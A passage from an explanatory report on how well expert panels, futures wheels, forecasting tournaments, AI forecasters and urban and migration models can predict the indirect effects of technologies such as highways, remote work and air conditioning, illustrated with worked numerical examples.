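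Even when someone foresees an effect, officials may have no good way to tell that the forecast is right. If fewer than half of published predictions come true, and expertise is little guide to which, an official in 1900 who acted on all of them would have prepared for things that didn't happen more often than not. Collingridge concluded that governments should favour decisions that are easy to reverse. Kahn and Wiener had similarly recommended in 1967 that more flexibility be built into systems and programmes.

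## Can expert panels, forecasters and structured exercises find indirect effects?

Structured exercises can help people list a technology's possible indirect effects, and forecasting tournaments can give fairly reliable probabilities for events a year or so away. Nobody has shown that any method gives reliable probabilities for effects as slow as the growth of suburbs.

Listing an effect and judging how likely it is are separate tasks. The committee of 1937, for example, listed an effect of air conditioning on southern cities without judging how likely it was. The main methods divide the work like this:

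| Method | What people do | What they end up with |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi panel | Answer questionnaires separately, see a summary of the answers, and answer again | Dates and probabilities, plus a list from the first round |
| Futures wheel | Draw a technology's consequences in rings | A list |
| Cross-impact analysis | Estimate how each event would change the chances of the others | Adjusted probabilities for a list they already had |
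| Scenario planning | Write several contrasting futures | Plans tested against each future, usually without probabilities |
| Technology assessment | Research one technology in depth and consult the people it affects | A list of effects and policy options |
| Forecasting tournament | Give probabilities, which the organisers later score | Probabilities with a known track record |

### The Delphi panel

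The RAND Corporation, a think tank, developed the Delphi method because committees forecast badly. A forceful member can sway the rest, and people dislike abandoning an opinion they have stated in public. Delphi panellists therefore don't meet and don't know who gave which answer. The National Academies' *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies* lists the method's defining features as anonymity, controlled feedback and a statistical summary of the group's answers.

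In the best-known early study, Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, approached about 150 experts, of whom 82 took part. They formed six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons. Each panel answered four questionnaires about two months apart. The science panel went through these steps:

1. Members listed inventions that they thought the world urgently needed and could have within 50 years. Gordon and Helmer edited the answers into 49 items.
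2. Members estimated the chance of each item arriving in each of several periods. Gordon and Helmer worked out when each person thought an item would reach a 50% chance, and took the median.
3. On ten items the panel roughly agreed, so members heard the consensus and could object. On 17 of the others, Gordon and Helmer asked people with unusual dates for their reasons.
4. Members read the minority's reasons and gave new dates.

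The panel's median date for the wide use of drugs that change personality was 2050 at first, then 2000, and finally 1983. The range of the middle half of the answers narrowed from 66 years to 20. But Gordon and Helmer had reworded the item along the way to exclude alcohol, and they were unsure whether this had moved the median. The narrower range also doesn't show that the final date was accurate, since people can converge on a wrong answer.

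The automation panel considered indirect effects, including the loss of a quarter of existing jobs to the automation of offices and services. A third of the panel expected social upheaval, while the majority thought measures such as retraining would prevent the worst of it. None of the panel's 25 items was a change in where people would live. Gordon and Helmer wrote that a study like theirs "cannot hope to uncover the unexpected".

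*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) reports experiments RAND ran in 1968, in which groups, mostly of students, estimated facts that the researchers could look up. Anonymous feedback made the group's estimate more accurate more often than not, while face-to-face discussion tended to make it less accurate. This is good evidence for anonymity, but a panel that estimates present facts well may know little about the next fifty years.

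Most of the forecasts that Mullins scored from the 1964 study were wrong. In a 1974 review that RAND itself published, the psychologist Harold Sackman recommended that governments and companies stop using conventional Delphi until experiments had shown that it worked.

### The futures wheel

The futurist Jerome Glenn devised the futures wheel in 1971 to help people think past a technology's first effects. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) describes a version with three rings. A team writes a trend in the middle of a sheet and asks what would happen next if it occurred. Members add a consequence to the first ring if everybody finds it plausible. They then ask the same question about each consequence to fill the second ring, and again for the third.

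If the trend is "most families own a car", the first ring might include faster trips to work and a need for parking. The second ring would then include houses built farther out because trips are faster, and the third would include suburban shops that serve those houses. Watkins's experts of 1900, who each kept to their own subject, could have benefited from an exercise like this.

If every entry leads to five more, the wheel has 5 entries in the first ring, 25 in the second and 125 in the third, and the method has no way to pick out the few that matter. It also can't settle the question that most forecasters of the telephone failed to answer, because "offices gather downtown" and "families move to the suburbs" would sit on separate branches and nobody would be asked to compare them. Requiring everyone to agree probably removes some silly ideas, but it also removes any good idea that a single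 member finds far-fetched.

Researchers have recently tested whether AI helps teams fill in the wheel. Govers and colleagues ran ten workshops with 54 people, some with AI assistance and some without. AI improved the teams' assessments of a chatbot companion but made little difference for a system that allocates kidneys to transplant patients, where specialist knowledge matters more. Participants used the AI more to sort and refine ideas than to come up with them.

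Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, compared two lists of risks as starting points for futures wheels about a companion chatbot. One list came from language models that played people with a stake in the chatbot, such as designers, regulators and users, and passed ideas to one another. The other came from AI practitioners. Forty young chatbot users from non-Western countries, in eleven teams, then filled in the wheels, with each team starting from one of the lists. The teams with the models' list found more risks overall, and in particular more systemic risks, which are the closest to indirect effects.

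A longer list is useful because people can't prepare for effects they haven't thought of, but neither group of researchers could check whether the listed effects will happen. They counted ideas and rated them for qualities such as plausibility and novelty. A futures wheel drawn in 1900 could have scored well on both by including personal aircraft, which never became common.

### Cross-impact analysis

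Gordon and Helmer's panels estimated a date for each item separately, although some items would make others more or less likely. In the later 1960s the two men developed cross-impact analysis to account for these links. Experts first estimate the chance of each event on its own, then how that chance would change if each of the other events happened. A computer goes through the events in random order, uses each event's current chance to decide at random whether it happens, and adjusts the chances of the remaining events. It repeats this process many times.

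A small example shows what this adds. Suppose a panel in 1920 had considered whether most new factories would open in villages, and gave these invented figures:

| Event | Chance it happens | Chance of village factories if it does | Chance of village factories if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power lines reach most villages | 60% | 55% | 17.5% |
| Trucks replace most rail deliveries | 50% | 20% | 60% |

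Both rows imply the same 40% chance of village factories before anyone knows what will happen to power lines or trucks. The first row gives 0.6 × 55% + 0.4 × 17.5% = 40%. Experts' first answers often fail this check, and revealing these inconsistencies is one of the method's benefits.

The next step is to combine the two influences. Odds of 40% are 2 to 3. If power lines arrive, the odds become 55 to 45, which is 1.83 times higher. If trucks take over, they become 1 to 4, which is 0.375 times as high. If the two influences act separately, the odds with both are 2/3 × 1.83 × 0.375, or about 0.46, which is a chance of 31%. The four combinations come out like this:

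| Chance of village factories | Trucks take over | Trucks don't |
|---|---|---|
| Power lines reach villages | 31% | 73% |
| They don't | 7% | 32% |

Both things happened. A forecaster who thought only about power lines, as Pinchot largely did, would have raised the chance of village factories from 40% to 55%, while one who also considered trucks would have lowered it to 31%. Ogburn needed this calculation to deal with opposing tendencies.

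The answer is only as good as the figures in the first table, and the experts have to guess all of them. The number of guesses also grows quickly with the number of items. The science panel's 49 items would have needed 49 × 48, or 2,352, judgments about pairs, and the experts would have had no basis for most of them. Few people seem to have checked cross-impact forecasts against outcomes, so the method's main proven use is to expose contradictions.

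### Scenario planning

Scenario planners don't try to decide which future is most likely. They write several and ask whether a plan would work in each. Herman Kahn, who later co-wrote the list of a hundred innovations, popularised the technique at RAND, and the oil company Shell adopted it around 1970. In one common version, the planners:

1. choose a decision, such as whether a city should build a new railway to its centre;
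2. list the forces that would affect it;
3. pick the two that are both important and highly uncertain, such as how many days people will work in the office and whether the region will grow;
4. combine the two extremes of each into four futures and write a story for each one;
5. look for a plan that does tolerably well in all four, and for early signs of which future is arriving.

Shell's planners, led by Pierre Wack, described a sharp rise in oil prices before the 1973 embargo, and the company is said to have reacted faster than its rivals as a result. This success is famous, but it may be unrepresentative because people rarely retell the scenarios that companies wrote and never needed.

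Scenarios are a reasonable way to think about an effect whose direction is unknown, but a poor way to estimate its probability. Adding details makes a story seem more believable, although each detail makes the whole story less likely to come true. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts to work through scenarios and then give each possible outcome a probability. Their probabilities added up to more than 100%, because imagining each story made it seem more likely and they hadn't lowered the probabilities of the others to match.

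### Technology assessment and Bauer's alternative

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to warn it about the effects of new technologies, and closed it in 1995. A board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, governed the office. A study usually began when a congressional committee asked for one. If the board approved, a small staff team recruited an advisory panel of specialists, companies, unions and others with something to gain or lose. The team commissioned papers, held workshops and sent drafts to outside reviewers. The final report set out options for Congress without recommending one.

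Joseph Coates, who worked at the Office of Technology Assessment in the 1970s, defined technology assessment as the study of effects on society, especially those that are "unintended, indirect, or delayed". The office's teams spent much more time than a Delphi panel does on how an effect would come about. This probably helped the office's 1995 report on cities outperform more famous forecasts. But that is one of roughly 750 reports, and most of the others discussed choices facing Congress without making forecasts that anyone could score.

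*Second-Order Consequences* (1969), by Raymond Bauer with Richard Rosenbloom and Laure Sharp, examined how to study the wider effects of a technology, using the American space programme as its main case. Bauer doubted that anyone could reliably predict such effects far ahead. He put more weight on detecting them early, and had already argued in the 1960s for regular social statistics that would show a change while a government could still respond.

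Only about half of the interstate highways' effect on central cities had appeared by 1970, so someone watching for it could have acted before the rest did. But population counts alone would not have shown that highways were responsible. Baum-Snow needed the 1947 highway plan and forty years of population figures to show that.

### Tournaments and conditional questions

Tetlock began studying forecasting in the 1980s, when he noticed that eminent analysts disagreed about how the Cold War was going. This made him wonder what the word "expert" meant (Harford 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Over the next two decades he collected probability forecasts from 284 experts and scored their accuracy. On average the experts did worse than simple rules that extended recent trends, and their accuracy fell towards chance for events about five years away.

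In a tournament, the organisers write questions that have a closing date and a clear rule for deciding the answer, such as "Will the Census Bureau estimate that Manhattan had fewer than 1.6 million residents in July 2028?" A question like "Will remote work empty New York?" is too vague to score. Forecasters give probabilities and can revise them as news arrives. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an 80% chance to an event scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

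American intelligence agencies sponsored a large forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. Tetlock's team picked out the top 2% of its volunteers, known as superforecasters, who continued to do well in later years. Most questions closed within a year, so the organisers had hundreds of results to help them tell skill from luck.

Forecasters get almost no feedback on questions about slow effects, because someone who forecasts thirty years ahead may live to see only one result. Distant prizes are also a weak incentive, since at 5% interest $100 paid in thirty years is worth about $23 today. Organisers can ask about early signs instead, but deciding which signs matter also requires a forecast.

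Organisers can ask about an indirect effect with a pair of conditional questions, one about the outcome if the technology spreads and one about the outcome if it doesn't. Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the gap between the answers may not be the technology's effect, because something else may cause both the technology's spread and the outcome.

Suppose remote work has no effect on a city's population, but an epidemic would increase remote work and also drive people away. There is a 20% chance of an epidemic. If it comes, there is a 90% chance that remote work will be common and a 60% chance that the population will fall. Otherwise the chances are 30% and 20%. A forecaster who knows all this should give a 37% chance of a fall if remote work is common and 21% if it isn't. The 16-point gap is entirely due to the epidemic.

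One remedy is to ask separately about a future with an epidemic and one without. But ten such complications, each of which may or may not occur, produce 1,024 combinations, too many for people to work through. Only one future in each pair can happen, so nobody can check the predicted difference between them.

Conditional questions can still link a result that comes quickly to a danger that may take longer to appear. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a randomised trial of how much language models improve people's laboratory skills. Superforecasters predicted its result more accurately than specialists in biosecurity and virology. The forecasters also thought that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold improvement, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would double. The researchers could check the prediction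 about the trial within months, but they can't check the doubling the same way, because a rare event may not happen whichever probability was right.

### Forecasters' record on AI

Forecasters with good records on other questions have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve. Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most other forecasts. It scored 94% by September.

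AI's progress in mathematical research surprised forecasters even more. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. In 2025 the median expert in Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues' *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or help substantially, by 2040. According to Alexander, leading human and AI forecasters still put the chance of a solution in 2026 at about 5% that summer. In September OpenAI published an AI solution to the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

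Some forecasts were closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. On a test of simple computer tasks the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%, and on a cybersecurity test forecasters were 20 points too low. These forecasts looked about a year ahead or less. They were again too low, and errors in the same direction accumulate over longer periods.

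The company heads forecast well, as the telephone builders did in Pool's study. They also benefit from optimism, so their forecasts would have been much less accurate if progress had slowed.

Most forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on economic output or employment by late 2026. Their accuracy is less reassuring because they also expected AI to be much weaker than it was. Their forecasts don't show what they would have predicted about jobs if they had known how good AI would be. A pair of conditional questions would have shown this.

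The longest-range dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports an April and May survey of the institute's panel. The survey asked about AI that could outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047.

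The experts' answers imply that this AI has an even chance of arriving by some date probably in the late 2050s. The often-quoted date of 2050 assumes that the AI arrives this century, which they consider 80% likely, so the chance by 2050 is about half of that, or 40%. They answered before the mathematical results of September, and given their record, the AI may well arrive much earlier.

The same survey asked how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that it would be like electricity's and another 35% that it would be greater. These estimates can help a government decide how much attention AI deserves, but planners can't use them to predict where people will live.

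### Language models as forecasters

AI systems have quickly become good forecasters. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still ahead on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing test, where the best model had a Brier score of 0.101. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

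The comparison has weaknesses. The superforecasters last answered ForecastBench's questions in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on newer ones. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems keep improving while the human results they are compared with stay fixed. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' work, but the objection is sound. The institute acknowledged the problem and planned to collect new human forecasts in the autumn.

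Many of the questions also come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and forecasters see the market's price along with the question. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested did worse than they would have by copying the price, and none reliably beat it.

Live contests avoid the problem of old human answers. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly sets a team of its professional forecasters against the ten best AI systems. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the AI team's average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero would be a tie:

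| Contest | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every AI system.

Some researchers have instead tested models on past questions, which gives immediate results but can leak the answers to the model. Its training data may include the outcome, and a search restricted to old pages can return one that was updated later. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that leakage takes many forms and makes such results hard to trust.

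Even the choice of questions can give away the answer. Suppose a researcher in 2026 collects questions that already have answers, and one asks whether New York's population will fall below eight million before 2050. The answer must be yes, because a "no" couldn't be known until 2050. ForecastBench avoids leaks by asking only about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. However, *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* notes that live forecasts can't be repeated under the same conditions, so it is hard to find out why a system failed.

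Cheap AI forecasters make it practical to both list possible indirect effects and judge how likely each one is. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 forecasting questions and work out the answers several months later. A similar system could turn every entry in a futures wheel into a dated question and estimate its probability, which would be too tedious for a human panel. But only the entries that resolved soon would provide feedback for improving its forecasts.

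AI systems may be worse at the conditional questions needed to forecast indirect effects. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found in tests in about late 2025 that models did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. He reports that the institute is now testing causal forecasts in Freeciv, a computer game about building a civilisation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on, so they see what happens with and without the change. This should show whether a model can tell a cause from a coincidence in a world with fixed rules, but not whether it can foresee a mortgage law or a green belt.

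## Can models of cities and migration predict what a technology will do?

Models of cities can usually predict which way a technology will move people, provided the modeller supplies an estimate of how much it will change the cost of travelling, trading or keeping cool. They are much worse at predicting the size of the effect, and worse still at predicting which neighbourhood or town will gain. Economists and planners have built three main kinds of model. The simplest represents a single city with one centre, the second simulates a real city's households, jobs and traffic, and the newest links thousands of real places through trade, commuting and migration.

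### A city with one centre

William Alonso, Edwin Mills and Richard Muth developed the single-centre model in the 1960s. Everyone works in the middle of a circular city and chooses how far out to live. People who live farther out spend more on travel, so they will only live there if land is cheaper. In equilibrium, rent falls with distance just fast enough to offset the cost of travel:

lot size × fall in land rent per mile = extra travel cost per mile

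Suppose each household has a quarter of an acre and one commuter who works in the city centre. Each mile from the centre adds 500 miles of driving over 250 working days. At $1.20 a mile for the car and the driver's time, that costs $600 a year, so land rent must fall by $2,400 an acre with each mile. If the city has about 800,000 households and we ignore streets and shops, its radius is 10 miles. If farmers pay $200 an acre for the land beyond the edge, an acre in the centre rents for $24,200 a year. Every household pays $6,050 a year for land and travel together, wherever it lives.

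Now suppose a new technology halves the cost of each mile. The result depends on what else changes:

| | Before | Same households, same lots | Same households, lots twice as big | Newcomers arrive until the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Households | 800,000 | 800,000 | 800,000 | 3.2 million |
| Radius | 10 miles | 10 miles | 14 miles | 20 miles |
| Land rent per acre in the centre | $24,200 | $12,200 | $8,700 | $24,200 |
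| Land and travel per household | $6,050 | $3,050 | $4,340 | $6,050 |

In every case, rents fall more slowly with distance than before, but the city's area can stay the same, double or quadruple. Cheaper travel spreads the city out only if people use the savings to buy more land or other people move in. In the last column, the newcomers bid rents back up, so landowners get the whole gain, much as New Zealand's landowners got most of the gain from frozen mutton. That column also assumes that wages stay the same while the city quadruples, which is unlikely.

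H. G. Wells came close to the last column of this table when he squared the distance people could travel in an hour. The table helps explain his error about population. He needed to know how many people would come and how much land each would want, and he couldn't work out either from the speed of a train.

The model explains why homes are denser near the centre, where land is expensive. Since the 1950s, researchers have known that density falls by a roughly constant percentage with each mile from the centre. In *Modeling the spatial growth of cities*, Marquis and Barthelemy (2025) object that many modellers have started from this curve and looked for equations that reproduce it. Marquis and Barthelemy would rather start from basic principles and check several predictions at once. This is a good criticism, since very different models can produce the same curve. Marquis and Barthelemy also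 point out that equilibrium models assume perfect knowledge of the market and generally give little idea of how a city changes over time.

A forecaster also needs to know when the changes will happen. In the table, the city moves immediately from one equilibrium to the next, but the interstates took decades to have their full effect on central cities. The assumption that all jobs are in the centre has also become less accurate, since most American metropolitan jobs were outside central cities by 1990.

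### Simulating a real city

In 1964 Ira Lowry of the RAND Corporation published a model of Pittsburgh that dropped some of these simplifications. It divided the region into small zones and took the location of "basic" jobs, such as those in steel mills, as given. The calculation then went round in a loop:

1. Place the basic workers' households in zones around their jobs, with fewer in zones farther away.
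2. Place the shops, schools and other services that those households need near them.
3. Place the households of the people who work in those services.
4. Repeat until hardly anything changes.

Suppose there are 100,000 basic jobs, each job supports 2.5 residents, and every five residents need one service job. The first round adds 250,000 residents and 50,000 service jobs, the second 125,000 residents and 25,000 jobs, and so on. The totals settle at 200,000 jobs and 500,000 residents.

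A planner could use Lowry's model to estimate where people would live if a new road made some zones easier to reach. But the user had to supply the location of basic jobs, so the model couldn't forecast that trucks would let the mills themselves move. For many of the technologies in the earlier sections, the location of those jobs was the main thing to forecast.

In 1973 the planner Douglass Lee argued that large urban models tried to do too much at once, needed too much data, cost too much and were still too coarse for real decisions. Planners largely stopped using them for a time. Oregon Metro (2014), the regional government of the Portland area, attributes their revival to better computers, databases and digital maps, and to the demands of planning policy. The newer models also include land markets.

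Current simulations often follow individual households and buildings. UrbanSim's *How well do urban models predict the future of cities?* tests the company's model of the Kansas City region. The model started from 2010, simulated the property market block by block for ten years, and produced a household count for each census tract, an area of about 4,000 people. The company then compared these counts with the 2020 census.

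The correlation between the predicted and actual number of households in each tract was 0.974, where 1 would be a perfect match. A forecast of no change would also have scored well, because tracts with many households in 2010 usually still had many in 2020. When UrbanSim compared predicted and actual changes, the correlation was 0.734, so the model accounted for a little over half of the variation in growth between tracts.

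That is still a good result for areas this small. The company also didn't add corrections for each neighbourhood until the model matched the past, as modellers commonly do. Such corrections hide errors and make a model less responsive to new conditions. The model could also predict a loss of households, while many others can only add them.

There are reasons to discount the result somewhat. The company sells the model and planned to use the same benchmark to judge each design change. If developers keep the changes that raise the 2020 score, the score gradually stops being an independent test. A correlation also doesn't show whether the predicted changes are the right size. If the model had predicted exactly twice the actual change everywhere, the correlation would still have been perfect.

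The test's main limitation for predicting the effects of technology is that it covers ten years of fairly ordinary growth. It ends with the April 2020 census, just as remote work suddenly spread. *GenAI Models Capture Urban Science but Oversimplify Complexity* (2025) argues that older rule-based simulations rely on fixed assumptions and work poorly for cities that telework, self-driving vehicles and online platforms are changing.

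### Linking many places

A model of one city can't show whether people will leave for another. The Rosen-Roback framework, which Glaeser and Tobio used for the South, covers many cities but assumes that goods and people move between them for free. *Spatial Economics* (Redding 2024) describes how economists first added transport costs to models with a few identical regions, and later built "quantitative spatial models" of real places that differ in productivity, pleasantness and access to markets.

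Economists use these models in two stages. First, they use actual wages, populations and travel or trade costs to work out how productive and pleasant each place must be for people to live where they do. Then they change one thing, such as the cost of freight, and calculate new wages, rents and populations. Economists used a model of this kind to forecast the effect of remote work on Los Angeles, and correctly predicted that residents would move outward.

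Desmet, Nagy and Rossi-Hansberg (2018), in *The Geography of Development*, built a model of the whole world, divided into cells of one degree of latitude by one degree of longitude. In the model, firms in cells with large markets invest more in new technology, and some of it spreads to other cells. Crowding makes a place less pleasant, and people face barriers to moving.

Moving costs help explain why many people live in places with low wages. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has about the same population density as the United States and far lower wages. If people could move freely, the only explanation would be that Congo is one of the most pleasant places on earth. Desmet and colleagues estimated how well off people are from surveys in which they rate their own lives, and inferred moving costs from changes in population.

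They then tested the model with a backcast. They set it up to match the world of 2000, ran it backward to 1870, and compared the results with historical populations, country by country:

| Year reached | Countries | Correlation for population | Correlation for growth from that year to 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 152 | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| 1950 | 53 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| 1913 | 76 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| 1870 | 76 | 0.68 | 0.34 |

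As in Kansas City, growth is the harder test. The 0.74 for 1950 to 2000 is impressive for a model that omits decolonisation and changes in trade policy. The model did much worse over a single decade, probably because temporary shocks matter more in short periods. Going back to 1870, it accounts for only about 12% of the variation in growth.

The backcast is easier than a real forecast in one way, because the model starts with data from 2000 about each place. An economist in 1950 would not have known which countries would become productive. The backcast also doesn't test the model's predictions for places within countries. The results for each cell would show whether the model could have predicted the growth of Arizona, but Desmet and colleagues added the cells up to whole countries, for which historical figures are easily available. The comparison also doesn't include a simple benchmark,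 such as extending each country's earlier trend.

### How much the answer depends on the model

Models can agree on the direction of an effect but differ widely on its size. When Desmet and colleagues raised trade costs by 40% in their model, the world's real output fell by 30%. In standard models without innovation or geography within countries, a similar change reduces income by about 2.3%. The loss is about thirteen times larger in Desmet and colleagues' model mainly because smaller markets discourage firms from innovating. Anyone using these models to forecast the effect of much cheaper freight would first have to decide how strongly innovation responds to market size.

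Long-range forecasts can change direction depending on their assumptions about migration. In the 2018 model, if barriers to migration stay as they are, the crowded regions of Africa and Asia that are now poor eventually become the most productive, and North America and Europe fall behind. This takes centuries, and the world economy needs about 400 years to settle down. If people could move freely, 70% of the world's population would move to another country immediately, and the regions would not switch places.

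*Human Capital Accumulation Across Space* (Desmet, Nagy and Rossi-Hansberg, 2026) adds schooling, whose cost differs from place to place, to the three economists' earlier model. Regions with better-educated workers invest more in technology suited to those workers, and over two centuries the model mostly predicts that rich regions stay rich and poor regions stay poor. The two models cover different periods, so their predictions don't directly contradict each other. Still, adding one plausible feature led to a very different long-run prediction, and no one can test either prediction in time to use it.

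### When a perfect fit makes forecasts worse

More detailed data don't necessarily improve a model's predictions. *Spatial Economics for Granular Settings* (Dingel and Tintelnot, 2020) compares two models of commuting in New York City. In the simple one, the cost of a commute depends on how long it takes by public transport. In the flexible one, every pair of census tracts has its own commuting cost, chosen so that the model exactly reproduces the number of people who travel between them.

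New York has about 4.6 million pairs of home and work tracts and only 2.5 million commuters, so most pairs are empty. More than 40% of commuters are in pairs with five or fewer people. Many of these small counts are partly due to chance, but the flexible version of the model treats them as permanent features of the city.

Suppose a thousand similar pairs each have a true average of one commuter. By chance, about 370 of them will have none in a given year, and about 60 will have three. Employment then rises by 20%, so the true average becomes 1.2. The flexible version predicts 3.6 commuters for the pairs that had three and none for the pairs that were empty. The next count will average 1.2 in both groups, so the model predicts an increase for the first group when its numbers are about to fall, and misses the growth in the second.

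Dingel and Tintelnot tested this on 83 tracts where employment jumped between 2010 and 2012. One was the area around 111 Eighth Avenue, a building Google bought in late 2010. They gave both versions the actual increase in jobs and asked where the new workers would live. The simple version was more accurate in 80 of 83 cases. The flexible version's predictions were negatively correlated with the actual changes in more than half of them.

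The flexible version captures some things that travel times miss. In 2010, 827 people lived just beside Columbia University and worked there, many of them in homes the university owned, while the simple version predicted 70. But in simulations where only travel time mattered, the flexible version's predictions became reliable only with 10 to 100 times as many commuters as New York has. Smoothing the commuting data first, without adding any information about travel times, also improved the predictions substantially.

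Even a correct model leaves uncertainty about small areas, because individual people have their own reasons for living where they do. Dingel and Tintelnot simulated the second headquarters that Amazon planned for New York and later abandoned. The effects on the city as a whole hardly varied between runs, but the effects on most census tracts varied considerably, even though the headquarters' location was an input to the model. Forecasting what a technology will do to a neighbourhood usually requires forecasting where employers will locate as well.

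### Checking a forecast of air conditioning

All of these models need an estimate of how many people will adopt the technology. In *Why Did Air Conditioning Adoption Accelerate Faster Than Predicted?*, Davis and Gertler (2025) checked an adoption forecast they had published in 2015. They point out that researchers rarely go back to see how accurate their long-range predictions were.

Their original forecast used a 2010 survey of 27,655 Mexican households. They estimated how a household's chance of owning an air conditioner rose with its spending and the local heat, allowing spending to have a stronger effect in warm places. They then assumed spending would grow by 2% a year after inflation, took future temperatures from climate models, and calculated how many households would own an air conditioner.

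The forecast was for air conditioner ownership in Mexico to rise from 12.7% of households to 16.0% by 2022. Ownership rose to 18.5%, which left the country with nearly a million more air conditioners than predicted.

Davis and Gertler then looked for the cause by correcting one part of the forecast at a time:

| Version of the forecast | Predicted rise, in points | Share of the actual rise |
|---|---|---|
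| Original | 3.3 | 57% |
| With actual spending and temperatures | 1.5 | 25% |
| With the 2022 distribution of population | 3.3 | 57% |
| With a more flexible statistical model | 3.6 | 63% |

- **Income and weather.** Their temperature forecasts were about right. But Mexico's economy grew unexpectedly slowly, and average household spending in 2022 was 154,000 pesos instead of the 196,000 they expected. With the correct figures, the model would have predicted an even smaller rise.
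- **Migration.** If many Mexicans had moved to hotter places, more of them would have bought air conditioners. Few did.
- **The statistical model.** They let a machine-learning method choose from a larger set of curves and combinations, using only the 2010 data. It improved the forecast slightly.

What they had left out was the price of cooling. Electricity became 19% cheaper after inflation, largely because the government increased its subsidies. Air conditioners became 11% more efficient and cost about the same. Davis and Gertler combine these into a 30% fall in the price of cooling. (Multiplying the two changes gives about 27%, and both run to 2025, three years past the last household survey.)

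They then applied an estimate from the United States in 1960 that a 1% fall in price raised ownership of room air conditioners by about 0.59%. By that estimate, a 30% fall in price would raise ownership by 18%. This would raise their forecast from 15.9% to 18.8%, close to the actual 18.5%.

The match is less exact than it looks because the forecast it starts from assumed too much income growth. With actual spending, the model predicts that about 14.2% of households would own an air conditioner. Raising that by 18% gives 16.7%, so cheaper cooling explains a little over half of the gap. Some of the rest may come from quieter and more easily installed machines, or from applying an estimate for Americans in 1960 to Mexicans in 2022. Cheaper cooling is still the best explanation available, and it fits the fact that households became more likely to buy an air conditioner as their spending rose.

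Forecasters in 2010 might have foreseen a little over a third of the price change. Air conditioners had become 10% more efficient over the previous decade, and extending that trend would have worked well, but extending the trend in their prices would have failed because prices had halved over that decade and then stopped falling. Forecasters also expected electricity to become more expensive and didn't anticipate how hard it would be for politicians to remove subsidies.

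The conditions for this forecast were unusually good. The technology was decades old, the survey was large, the period was only twelve years, and the question was about adoption, which comes before any indirect effect. A migration model that used this forecast as an input would have included less than 60% of the actual growth in air conditioning.

The forecast was much more accurate about where air conditioner ownership would grow. Davis and Gertler expected it to rise 1.9 times as much in warm states as in the country as a whole, and it did, by 11.0 percentage points in warm states and 5.8 nationally. Heat largely determines where people want air conditioning, and which places are hot changes slowly.

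### When history decides the place

It is much harder to forecast where people and firms will locate when they mainly want to be near each other. The economist Paul Krugman showed why in a 1991 model that Redding summarises. The model has two identical regions. Farmers are spread evenly between them and can't move, but factory workers can. Firms save money by producing in one place and want to be near customers, and workers want to be near the factories whose goods they buy.

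When moving goods is expensive, factories stay in both regions to serve the farmers there. As transport gets cheaper, its cost falls past two thresholds. Below the first, manufacturing can stay concentrated in one region if it is already there. Below the second, an even split is no longer stable, and any small advantage grows until one region has all the factories. The model can't predict which region, because the two start out the same. This is a case of multiple equilibria, meaning that more than one arrangement would last once people had settled into it.

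If a new technology will concentrate an industry in one of ten equally suitable towns, a forecaster who understands this perfectly can be sure that the industry will concentrate but has only a 10% chance of naming the town. For example, a forecaster in 1975 could have expected software firms to cluster but would have had little reason to choose Seattle. Microsoft started in Albuquerque and moved to the Seattle area in 1979, near where its founders had grown up.

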